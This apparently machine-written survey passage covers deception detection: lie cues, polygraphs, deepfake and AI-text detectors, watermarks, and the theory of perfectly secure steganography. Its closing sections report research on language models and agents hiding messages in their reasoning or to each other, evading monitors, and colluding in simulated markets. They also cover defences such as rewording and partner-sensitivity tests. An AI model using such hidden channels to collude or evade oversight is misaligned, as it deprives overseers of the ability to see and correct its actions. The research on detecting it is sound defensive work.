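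Even cues that look strong may be weaker than published figures suggest. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) used simulations to show how small studies and selective publication can exaggerate them. A small study can find a significant result for a weak cue only if chance makes the cue look strong, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. In one case, the psychologist ten Brinke and colleagues combined facial expressions and wording to judge public appeals, some made by murderers, with 90% accuracy. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that the same signs failed when ten Brinke tested them on new cases.

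Well-known cues to lying can also mislead. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a study of more than 1,100 statements by people playing a game in which they could lie at will. Listeners quickly noticed pauses, shifts of gaze and other behaviors commonly associated with lying, but speakers produced them more often when telling the truth. Speakers who know what listeners look for may avoid it when they lie.

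With such weak evidence, people are bad at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged statements without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time. They recognized 47% of lies but also mistook 39% of truths for lies, so the total variation distance between their verdicts on lies and on truths was only 0.08.

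People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because the right signs are weak. Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared these explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* and concluded that weak signs are the main problem. If so, learning which signs to look for should help only a little.

### Software and language models as judges

A computer can combine many weak cues in a speaker's words and apply them consistently. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,653 programs that classify human statements as true or deceptive. On equal numbers of true and deceptive statements, the programs averaged 74.4% accuracy, compared with about 70% for methods in which trained people score statements by hand. The team suggests that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, which 25 years of better software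 have hardly raised.

If the limit on accuracy comes from the words themselves, no program that reads only the words can exceed it. But the limit may also come from poor data. Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements that researchers could fully check, and in many of the others nobody knew for certain who had lied. Bad data can also inflate scores. In a popular collection of hotel reviews, the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fake ones, so a program may partly learn to tell the two sources apart. Accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points when researchers tested programs on a different collection from the one they were trained on.

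Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical programs, but researchers had mostly used the large models without training them for the task. Smaller language models trained for it did somewhat better than the statistical programs. Loconte and colleagues searched for studies in March 2025, so their figures include no later models.

More recent work also gives mixed results. David Markowitz and colleagues ran 12 experiments in which more than 19,000 AI personas judged whether people were lying, and concluded that AI was not yet reliable enough for professional use (Michigan State University, 2025). *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) cites a study by Miah and colleagues in which accuracy was slightly above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80% for statements from real trials. The trial result is hard to interpret because researchers often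 infer who lied in court from the court's own decision, so a model may score well by predicting verdicts.

An accurate program does not necessarily make its users accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people advised by a program with an AUROC of 0.90 reached only 0.76 themselves, so they would have done better to accept its judgement every time. Liars can also use AI. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that a language model was better than people at making lies look true to an automated detector, while people were better at making truths look deceptive.

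### Testing for stress and testing for recognition

A polygraph records pulse, blood pressure, breathing and sweating, all of which can change with stress. In the usual procedure, the control question test, an examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about the crime, such as "Did you kill him?", with their reactions to questions about a minor offence that most people have committed and tend to deny, such as stealing something from work. In theory, a guilty person reacts more strongly to the questions about the crime, and an innocent person reacts more strongly to those about the minor offence.

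But an innocent suspect also has good reason to fear a question about murder. Psychologists call mistaking this fear for guilt the Othello error, after the Shakespearean character who takes his wife's distress as proof that she has betrayed him. Walczyk and colleagues list further criticisms from the National Research Council's review of the polygraph: examiners do not follow a standard procedure, they score results subjectively, and people can learn to beat the test. The council also found no adequate support for the central assumption that lying causes more arousal than telling the truth.

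The concealed information test, also called the guilty knowledge test, is used to detect whether a person recognises details of a crime. Suppose the police know that a murderer strangled the victim but have kept this secret. An examiner asks how the victim died and reads out a list: shot, stabbed, struck, strangled, poisoned. All five are equally plausible to an innocent person. The murderer recognises "strangled" and may sweat more or show a change in heart rate when hearing it. One explanation is that people automatically pay attention to things that are significant to them.

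This test assumes less than the control question test, because it does not require lying to cause stress or take effort. Suspects do not have to answer. The wrong options also provide a fair comparison, since an innocent person has no reason to fear one option more than another. If the examiner asks six questions with five options each, an innocent person has only a 1 in 15,625 chance of reacting most strongly to the correct option every time.

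However, the test works only if the culprit noticed and remembered the details, and innocent suspects have not learned them from a newspaper or a careless interviewer. The test also cannot distinguish a murderer from someone who saw the killing. It reveals what someone knows, so it exposes a lie only if the person has denied knowing it. It does not help with lies about intentions or opinions, or when the examiner does not know the facts of the crime.

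The computer version of the recognition test again relies partly on the assumption that lying takes extra effort. Participants must press "no" to deny recognising the critical detail, so slower responses may reflect recognition, the effort of suppressing a truthful "yes", or both. Suchotzki and colleagues cite evidence that reaction times mainly measure the suppression, while sweating depends more on attention to a significant detail. Researchers have also adapted the recognition test to language models.

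### Making lies harder to tell

If lying already takes more effort, giving people another demanding task might overload liars and make them easier to spot. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* by combining 21 reaction-time studies with 792 participants. People answered faster when telling the truth than when lying, with or without the extra task, but the task did not widen the gap. The effect size (d) was 1.45 without it and 1.28 with it, because the extra task slowed truthful answers, which normally come quickly and easily. Brennan and Hutchison had students remember patterns of dots while they answered, and the effect of this extra task differed between their two experiments.

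Interviewers have reported more success with other ways of making lying harder. They ask suspects to tell their stories in reverse order, or ask questions the suspects are unlikely to have prepared for. Someone who invented a dinner at a restaurant may have rehearsed the menu but not where the toilets were. Unlike a memory task, unexpected questions also make liars add details that may conflict with the facts. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier review in which methods that make lying harder gave 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for standard interviews. They caution that researchers often develop interview methods on small samples and test them on the same cases, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy.

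Strategic use of evidence is an interviewing technique that relies on conflicts between a suspect's account and what the police already know. Suppose the police have a recording of a suspect's car entering a car park beside a shop an hour before a burglary there. The interviewer holds back the recording at first, because a guilty suspect who knows about it can make up an innocent reason for the visit. The interviewer asks the suspect to describe the evening, then asks more specific questions, such as whether anyone else had used the car and whether the suspect had been near the shop. The interviewer reveals the recording only after these questions. A guilty suspect who has denied being in the area then has to change the story or contradict the evidence, while an innocent suspect has probably mentioned the car park already.

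The method can catch someone who lies without effort or stress, because the clue is a contradiction between the story and the recording. It works only if the suspect does not anticipate the evidence. A cautious liar can admit visiting the car park and lie only about what happened inside the shop. Innocent people can also contradict the evidence, for instance if they forgot the visit or were there for a meeting they want to keep secret.

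## Do forged images, recordings and texts keep signs of forgery?

Police can use a recording to catch a liar who shows no sign of effort, but only if the recording is genuine. Forged photographs used to contain mistakes that a careful examiner could find. AI models that generate whole images, videos, voices or texts avoid many of those mistakes. Detectors can still find differences between generated and genuine material, but a sign that exposes one model's output often doesn't expose the next model's.

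### What a camera leaves in a photograph

A camera leaves faint traces in every picture it takes. The light detectors in a sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, so all its pictures share a pattern of noise. Most sensors record only one colour at each point, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring points, so nearby pixels are related in a regular way. JPEG compression then rounds off detail in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If someone alters the picture and saves it again, it shows signs of having been rounded twice. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review, cites methods for identifying a camera model from traces like these.

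The lighting in a scene can also reveal a forgery. In a photograph of a sunlit street, a straight line from the tip of a post's shadow through the top of the post leads to the sun's position in the picture, which may lie outside the frame. The lines for all other objects must meet at the same point. If a forger pastes in a person from another photograph, that person's line usually leads somewhere else. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) lists sensor noise, compression, lighting, reflections and the consistency of a file's metadata among the traditional cues of media forensics.

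The forger had to get all of these right, while the examiner needed to find only one error. Jones wanted intelligence services to gain this advantage by opening more channels. But many of the signs are evidence of editing but not of deceit. An honest photographer who brightens a picture and saves it again also leaves traces of two rounds of compression. Social media sites resize and recompress genuine photographs, which can erase the camera's signs altogether.

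An image generator produces the whole image at once, so it avoids many of the inconsistencies that arise when a forger combines two photographs. Its images have never passed through a camera sensor, but it learns from photographs and can imitate their noise as well as their other features. The signs it leaves depend on what its training data lacked and how its designers built it.

### Blinking, fine detail and the pulse

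Adults at rest blink about 17 times a minute. Li and colleagues noticed that people in the face-swapped videos of 2018 could go much longer without blinking, and they traced this to the training pictures. They estimated that a photograph taken at a random moment has about a 7.5% chance of catching a blink, and people rarely post the ones that do, so the software was trained on very few closed eyes. The team trained a neural network to tell open eyes from closed ones. It did so with an AUROC of 0.99, though that figure doesn't measure how well it detected fakes. The sign came from a gap in the training data, which developers could fill with pictures of closed eyes.

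Generated images also differed from photographs in their fine detail. An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall shapes to fine ones that carry sharp edges and grain. In photographs, the patterns keep getting weaker as they get finer. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) found that in generated images their strength stayed roughly constant at the finest scale. A simple classifier using three measurements of this effect detected generated images with up to 99.2% accuracy. Some researchers concluded that the kind of network that made these images was inherently unable to copy the fine detail of photographs.

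Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, showed that the problem came mainly from the last stage of generation. The generators they studied start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in stages, usually doubling its size each time. Only the last stage can produce the finest patterns, because the earlier grids are too coarse to hold them. Many generators enlarged the grid by inserting zeros between neighbouring values. A flat grey area with the values 5, 5, 5 then becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, which is the finest stripe pattern possible. The network can learn to smooth the stripes away, but its training did not directly reward it for matching photographs at that scale.

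Chandrasegaran and colleagues changed only the generators' last enlargement step, filling the gaps with copies or averages of neighbouring values instead of zeros. The excess fine detail disappeared in 22 of 24 experiments, and the new images easily got past the published classifier. Every generator that still inserted zeros in the last step showed the excess. The sign therefore came from a design choice that developers could change without making the images worse.

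Face-swapped videos can retain a detectable pulse. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, so software can recover a person's heart rate from an ordinary video. Several detectors relied on the assumption that face-swapping destroys this signal. In 2025, researchers filmed 12 people in a studio, measured the heartbeats of some of them with medical sensors, and made hundreds of face swaps from the videos. The swapped faces had the pulse of the person whose movements drove the video. Heart rates read from the fakes were wrong by an average of 1.9 or 3.2 beats per minute, depending on the face-swapping method, compared with 1.8 for the genuine videos.

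Earlier studies had mostly used low-quality videos, in which compression can damage the signal. Some of their detectors may not have relied on a pulse, since one separated real videos from fakes better when it used colour changes that repeated about 5 to 15 times a second, far faster than a human heart beats. The 2025 researchers think that differences in blood flow across the face may still reveal fakes, and a preliminary detector based on this idea had an AUROC of 0.87. Their explanation applies only to face swaps, because a video generated from a written description has no real person behind it whose pulse it could inherit.

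Missing blinks, excess fine detail and missing pulses all came from particular methods of forgery, but every forgery conflicts with what really happened. If a video shows a minister giving a speech she never gave, no one attended it, and the footage the forger altered may still be online. That evidence lies outside the file, so a program that examines only the pixels cannot use it.

### Detectors on material from the internet

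Researchers often test detectors on fakes they made themselves. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, instead collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that internet users had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Human analysts labelled each item as real or fake by looking for its original source, judging whether that source was trustworthy, and checking for signs such as lips out of sync with the voice.

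Freely available detectors did far worse on this material than on the datasets their developers had used. On average, AUROC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. One voice detector's AUROC dropped from 1.00 to 0.43, worse than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but the best were only 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images.

The fakes still differed from genuine material. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the same voice detector on 60% of the new collection, it scored 0.91 on the rest. They suggest that the original detectors had learned patterns found in older collections but not in current fakes. Some of those patterns may have had nothing to do with forgery. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a popular collection of generated images. A detector can do well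 on such a collection by learning which files came from which source.

When two analysts checked the same item, they disagreed less than 10% of the time, and Chandra and colleagues infer that a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy. But analysts can agree and still be wrong. The team also left out every item it could not label, which would probably have included any excellent fake with no traceable source, so the collection cannot show how many fakes leave no readable sign. The audio results may also overstate the accuracy of commercial detectors, because when the analysts could not trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

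### Detectors and the generators of 2026

Tests on current image generators show a similar drop. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent detectors that had been 91% to 98% accurate on older collections. The detectors were 57% to 83% accurate on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. A detector that the team trained on images from these two generators was 88% to 96% accurate, depending on the generator and the kind of image. This shows that the images still differ from photographs, but it doesn't show that the detector would recognise images from the next generator.

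A detector can miss nearly all forged images even when they still carry a sign of forgery. In *Fleet* (2026), a detector called SAFE caught 100% of the images from ProGAN, an early generator, but only 0.1% of those from Nano Banana Pro. Another detector, FreqNet, caught 57.6% of the same Nano Banana Pro images while wrongly flagging 25% of genuine images. If those rates hold in general, the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of image is at least 0.33, so SAFE missed a real difference. *SciFigDetect* (2026) reports a similar failure with scientific figures, where one detector recognised 95% of those made by a GPT model but only 12% of those made by Nano Banana.

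For video, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) matched 271 real clips of people speaking with 2,420 clips from seven current generators. The best of nine detectors had an average AUROC of 0.70, and several were close to 0.5. On clips from Grok Imagine, a detector called Effort scored 0.14, which means that it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real clips. Reversing its verdicts would give 0.86, so the fakes did differ clearly from the real clips. But nobody could know to reverse the verdicts without labelled examples, and doing so would make the detector worse on some of the other generators.

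Retraining produced mixed results. After Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on a small set of clips from one generator, HunyuanVideo, it scored at least 0.93 on three commercial generators it had not been trained on. Those generators' clips must share some sign with HunyuanVideo's. But the detector's score on a fourth commercial generator, Kling, stayed at about 0.70. Retraining on clips from a different generator barely changed its average score, and retraining on clips from yet another lowered it.

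People and detectors also seem to rely on different signs. In the same study, volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake. For one generator, LTX 2.3 starting from a real first frame, volunteers called 25.2% of the clips fake, so they could hardly tell these from real ones, but three detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.84. For Grok Imagine, people recognised 76.5% of the fakes, while the best detector scored only 0.67.

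In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on generated videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies. The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the generator. The team also simulated the effects of sharing a video on social media. AI models trained to spot generated videos caught 46% of the fakes on average before sharing and 1.4% afterwards. Sharing destroyed most of what these models relied on, even though it was not an attempt to hide anything.

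Results for voices are harder to compare. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reported in January that the main test collections contained no speech from the newest generators of 2024 and 2025, and that most research used neutral speech read aloud. Detectors appear to do better on newer tests. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper from a company that sells a detector, cites an October leaderboard on which 13 systems scored above 95%. The results from Deepfake-Eval-2024 are a reason to wait for tests on recordings from real frauds before relying on such scores.

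People have become worse at telling real voices from fake ones, mainly because they trust real voices less. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) tested 1,768 people on 138 voice generators and compared the results with a similar study from 2021. Listeners recognised 71.2% of the fakes, close to the earlier 72.9%, but accepted only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. Fakes can therefore do harm even when people recognise them, because they make it easier to dismiss a genuine recording.

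### How much difference is left in text?

A text has no shadows or sensor noise, so a detector has to rely mainly on patterns in the words. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that any such detector is limited by the total variation distance between human and AI-written text, which runs from 0 when the two have identical distributions to 1 when they don't overlap. At every threshold, the share of AI texts flagged can exceed the share of human texts flagged by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts.

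To get a limit on AUROC, they averaged the highest possible catch rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. If the catch rate could always be TV higher than the false-alarm rate, the average would be 1/2 + TV. But no detector can catch more than 100% of AI texts, and this cap removes TV²/2. That gives the ceiling mentioned earlier,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

which is 0.595 when TV is 0.1. The formula holds for any two distributions, and it also works backwards. The reversed video detector's AUROC of 0.86, for example, would be possible only if TV were at least about 0.48.

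Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to become harder as language models get better at imitating people, and offer some evidence from simulations and estimates of TV. Someone could also train a model to imitate one writer. But the formula does not give the value of TV, and a more capable model need not write more like a person. Developers usually train chatbots to be helpful and clear, which can give them a recognisable style even when they write very well.

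Chakraborty and colleagues accept the formula but object to applying it to a single short sample, because any remaining difference adds up over more text, as it did over many tosses of the biased coin. According to their theorem, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC)),

where TV is the distance for one sample and AUROC is the target. Raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles the number. They prove a version for samples that depend on each other as well, which matters because the sentences of an essay are not independent.

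This reply helps only when enough text from the same source is available. An investigator who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts, but a teacher may have only one essay from a student, and the student may have written only half of it and used a chatbot for the rest. If human and machine text have exactly the same distribution (TV is zero), no amount of text will help. Some systems for hiding messages are designed to achieve this, though ordinary chatbots are not.

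### Signs that the honest source adds

Watermarks and signed records are signs that a cooperative source adds on purpose, so they do not depend on forgers leaving traces. The maker of a generator can mark its output as artificial, or the maker of a camera can mark its photographs as genuine.

Sadasivan and colleagues describe a popular watermark for text. Before choosing each word or part of a word, the model uses a secret rule to divide its vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and favours the green list. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the rule can count the green words. Suppose half of the vocabulary is green each time. An unmarked text of 200 words will contain about 100 green words, give or take 7. If the marked model chooses green words 75% of the time, the count will be about 150, which would almost never happen by chance. In one test on news articles, a detector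 for this watermark caught 99.8% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones.

Watermarking increases the total variation distance (the statistical difference) between human and AI text, so a model can write as well as any person and still be easy to detect. But it covers only models whose developers use it, and Sadasivan and colleagues note that all the major models would need watermarks, because people who want to deceive could otherwise choose one without. They also showed that an outsider could write text that the detector wrongly attributed to the watermarked model. A detected watermark is therefore strong evidence of a text's origin only if nobody had a reason to fake it.

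C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for signing files. A camera or editing program computes a short code from the picture and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture afterwards, the code changes and the signature no longer matches. The signed record can also list the edits that an honest user made. Faking such a record is much harder than making a genuine one, but only because its designers used cryptography.

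Some cameras and image generators now attach these records. Their value depends on how many honest sources use them. Suppose 10% of genuine news photographs carry a valid signature and no fakes do. Based on the signature alone, the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake pictures is then 0.1, and the best possible accuracy is 55%. If 95% of genuine photographs were signed, the best possible accuracy would be 97.5%. Until signing is common, a valid signature can help show that a picture is genuine, but a missing one is only weak evidence that it is fake. Genuine files can also lose their records as they pass between programs and websites.

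Platforms can label AI-generated videos themselves, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a report that YouTube will detect and label them automatically. But if a video is uploaded without a mark, automatic labeling must rely on the same kind of detection that fails on videos from many current generators.

A signature also shows where a file came from, not whether its message is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a genuine photograph can mislead if its caption is false. Conversely, a company may use a generated voice in an advertisement without deceiving anyone. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that tests of whether a program can recognise synthetic media do not show that it prevents deception. When a fraudster imitates a manager on a live video call, a correct warning helps only if the employee receives it before sending the money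 and believes it.

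## Can a hidden message look exactly like an innocent one?

Steganography hides a message so that only the intended receiver knows it exists, and steganalysis is the attempt to detect such messages. Encryption alone hides what a message says, but an observer can still see that someone has sent a secret. Steganography can deceive without a lie, because every sentence in a letter may be true while the sender wants the censor to believe that the letter contains no other message.

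Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, date the scientific study of steganography to 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. A warden reads everything they send each other and will put both in solitary confinement if any of it looks like a code. Alice must write letters that pass for ordinary prison mail but tell Bob the plan. A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden also alters them. Postal censors did the same in the Second World War, sometimes deleting harmless-looking sentences in case they carried a hidden message.

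### Measuring the difference

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how well such a message is hidden. Let C(x) be the probability that an innocent sender sends the message x, and S(x) the probability that someone with a secret to hide sends it. The relative entropy between the two distributions is

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) × log₂(C(x)/S(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible messages. The ratio C(x)/S(x) is how many times likelier x is from an innocent sender. The formula takes the logarithm of this ratio and averages it over innocent traffic. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive if they differ at all. Cachin called a system perfectly secure when the relative entropy is 0. The two kinds of message are then statistically indistinguishable, and the warden can only guess.

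Perfect security is easy if innocent people already send random bits. Suppose the prisoners play a game by post and regularly send each other the results of fair coin tosses. Alice and Bob also share a secret list of random bits, which they drew up before their arrest. Alice writes her message as 0s and 1s, then flips each bit where the list has a 1. The encrypted message is equally likely to be any string of 0s and 1s of that length, so she can send it as heads and tails in place of real tosses. Bob uses the list to undo the flips. Encrypting the message took Alice extra work, but that work left no trace in the letter for the warden to find.

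The same method fails if the prisoners use a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Alice's encrypted message still has about 50% heads, and the relative entropy for each toss is

0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029.

For a single toss, this gives the warden an accuracy of only 55%. But relative entropy adds up over independent tosses, which makes it convenient for long messages. Over 1,000 tosses it reaches 29, and a warden who counts the heads can tell Alice's messages from innocent ones with more than 99.9% accuracy.

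### What the sender has to know

Alice can remove this mismatch if she knows how the coin is bent. When the next encrypted bit is 1, she reports heads. When it is 0, she reports tails 80% of the time and heads 20% of the time. Since the two bits are equally common, she reports heads 60% of the time overall, exactly as often as an innocent player would. Tails always means 0, but heads means 1 only 83% of the time, so Alice has to spread her message over more tosses for Bob to be nearly certain of it.

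Alice's rule is a coupling, which pairs two random quantities (here, encrypted bits and coin tosses) without changing the distribution of either. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method of hiding encrypted messages is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from such a coupling. It also shows that couplings carry the most information when they leave the least randomness in the pair as a whole. The theorem applies to any innocent distribution, including those of text, speech and images, but the sender has to know that distribution exactly.

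Alice can hide a message even if she doesn't know how the coin is bent, because heads followed by tails is exactly as likely as tails followed by heads. She can toss the real coin in pairs and, whenever a pair contains one of each, use their order to send an encrypted bit. With the 60% coin this carries about one bit every four tosses, and the warden has nothing to detect. In *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008), Boris and Daniil Ryabko built a perfectly secure system for a much larger class of sources, in which each item may depend on a limited number of earlier ones. The sender only has to know that limit. With long enough blocks, the system approaches the highest possible capacity, which for the bent coin would be about 0.97 bits per toss. They also showed that hiding runs into computational limits if the sender can assume nothing about the source.

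Hopper and colleagues assumed the sender knows even less. In their model, Alice can't describe the distribution of innocent letters, but she can produce as many samples as she likes. She and Bob share a secret rule that labels every possible letter 0 or 1 in a way that looks random, and the labels change after each letter. Alice drafts innocent letters until one has the label she wants to send, which takes about two drafts if the labels are evenly split. Anyone who could tell her letters from ordinary ones could also tell the secret rule from true randomness. The team proved that no feasible detector can do this, provided that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these one-way functions exist. The letters are therefore computationally indistinguishable from innocent ones, a weaker guarantee than Cachin's perfect security.

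The method also requires innocent letters to be unpredictable enough that no single one has a probability of half or more. A prisoner who always writes "All is well" cannot hide a message this way. Each draft must also be a perfect sample, independent of the others, of the letters Alice might have sent at that point in the correspondence. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions, because a person who has just written one letter may be unable to write the next as if the first did not exist. The method is also slow, since sending 10 bits in one letter would take about 1,000 drafts on average.

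All of these methods take more computation than sending an innocent message. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that the most efficient version of their method took about ten times as long as running the language model that produced the text. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes the method as too slow to be practical with a full vocabulary and reports some transmission errors. The extra computation doesn't change the distribution of the text, but a warden might detect it by noticing that the sender replies more slowly than usual or by inspecting the sender's computer. Hopper and colleagues include the time of each message in their definition of a channel because of such delays, so a sender who wants their guarantee also has to match the timing of innocent messages.

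### The square-root law

Most people who hide data in photographs don't know the distribution of innocent photographs, so their methods leave some mismatch between the altered photographs and innocent ones. How much they can hide safely then depends on how much innocent material, called the cover, they have to hide it in.

Suppose Alice wrongly believes that the bent coin is fair. She reports real tosses but replaces some of them, at places only she and Bob know, with encrypted bits. Each replacement lowers the expected number of heads by 0.1. For a warden who knows the coin's bias, the best test is to count the heads, but that count also varies by chance.

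| Tosses reported | Bits hidden | Expected drop in heads | Typical chance variation | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 490 | 54% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 490 | 85% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,900 | 54% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 4,900 | 85% |

With a hundred times as many tosses, Alice can hide only ten times as many bits at the same risk of detection. This square-root law holds because the drop in heads grows in proportion to the number of hidden bits, while the chance variation that conceals it grows only with the square root of the number of tosses. If Alice keeps replacing 1 toss in 1,000, the warden's accuracy rises from 54% with a million tosses to 85% with 100 million, and approaches 100% as the number of tosses grows further.

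*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) states this as a theorem. If the hidden content grows faster than the square root of the cover, some detector's error rate approaches zero. If it grows more slowly, no detector does much better than guessing. The simplest proof treats the pixels of an image as independent, like coin tosses. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the result to covers in which each element depends on the one before. Ker also showed that the secret key must grow at least in proportion to the message, because a short key allows too few combinations of hiding places.

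Experiments agree with the theory. *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, a 2008 study by Ker, Pevný and colleagues, tested three real methods of hiding messages in images, and Ker reports that detector performance followed the law. In *The square root law of steganography* (2017), Ker still called the law a robust rule of thumb.

The law helps to explain why image steganalysis often works. A photograph is like a bent coin with many biases that nobody has fully measured. A program that hides data by slightly changing pixels may preserve an image's colours and brightness but disturb relationships between neighbouring pixels that the program's designer never considered. A detector trained on photographs with and without hidden data can learn to recognise this disturbance. Ker describes the available statistical models of real images as very inaccurate, and Filler, Ker and Fridrich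 thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure system for complex covers such as digital media.

But the square-root law also protects people who hide very little. A single "yes" in a large photograph may be impossible to detect reliably, even if the sender uses a crude method and the warden is an expert. An organisation that sends thousands of such photographs is more likely to be caught, because the warden can combine weak evidence from all of them. Ker showed that the law still applies when a sender spreads a message over many images.

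### Text whose distribution is known

In the coin examples, the warden can catch Alice when she sends 50% heads and everyone else sends 60%. If the other prisoners switched to a fair coin, the evidence against her would disappear, even though she would be hiding the same message in the same way. The evidence comes from the mismatch with innocent traffic, not from the hiding itself.

Generative models make a mismatch easier to avoid. Nobody can write down the probability of a given holiday photograph, but a language model computes a probability for every word or part of a word it might write next. If people routinely send text from a particular model, anyone who can run that model with the same settings and prompt knows the innocent distribution exactly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues relied on this when they tested their method with models that generate text, speech and images. The measured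 relative entropy was never larger than the computer's rounding error. Three earlier methods left far larger differences on the same material.

The hidden messages are secure only in the sense that they match the model's own output. Text from GPT-2, the language model in those tests, is quite different from what most prisoners would write, so a warden who expected letters from a person might become suspicious without looking for a hidden message. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that senders often have no exact description of innocent traffic, and that what counts as normal changes over time, which also makes the warden's task harder. Their guarantee also assumes that the warden only reads the messages. A warden who changed a few words could destroy the hidden message. However, as people use AI to write more of their ordinary email and reports, more innocent traffic will have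 a distribution that a sender can copy.

### Measurements with language models

AI systems can also send hidden messages, either to each other or, through their written reasoning, to themselves. Cachin's measure is hard to apply to that reasoning because nobody has a reliable sample of innocent reasoning to compare it with. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that collecting one would be circular, since researchers would first have to know which examples contain nothing hidden. Normal reasoning also differs greatly between models. Strange wording is an unreliable sign of a hidden message, because it may be a harmless result of training and a hidden message may look entirely ordinary.

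Anwar and colleagues describe the steganographic abilities of current language models as nascent. In the 2025 studies they summarise, models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse at producing anything more complex. Agents that can use software tools appear more advanced. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, from June 2026, concludes that the most capable agents can already build sophisticated hidden channels, and that their main difficulty now is settling on compatible ones without prior agreement.

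One defence is to reword every message before passing it on, as the wartime censors did. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which rewording limited the hidden content to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. But in a 2025 study, single-bit messages optimised to survive rewording still got through more than 90% of the time. Rewording also can't remove a code that depends on what a message means, such as an agreement that any mention of the weather means "yes".

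Even a perfectly hidden message is useful only if it influences its receiver, and an overseer may be able to see that influence. Anwar and colleagues measure how much more a text helps a model that can decode it than a similar model that can't. In one experiment, they trained a model to reason about a simple task in private codewords. About 92% of the useful information in its reasoning was unavailable to a model without that training. In a related test, models without the code closed part of the gap when they had more time to reason, because they sometimes deciphered it.

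Denamganaï applied a similar idea to 50 simulated markets in which AI agents traded and some of the sellers could collude. In 20 of them, Denamganaï gave two sellers a private code. A monitor that read only the speaker's messages flagged none of the 50 markets. Another monitor, which read every seller's messages, flagged 9 of the 10 markets in which nobody was colluding.

Testing the partner's sensitivity to exact wording revealed the code much better than the first monitor, which had found nothing to act on in the messages themselves. The test replaced a message with a reworded version and measured how much the partner's next action changed, using the total variation distance between its actions before and after. It then subtracted the change in an uninvolved agent in the same position. The average difference was between 0.48 and 0.59 in the three kinds of comparison with a code, and between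 −0.10 and −0.01 in those without one.

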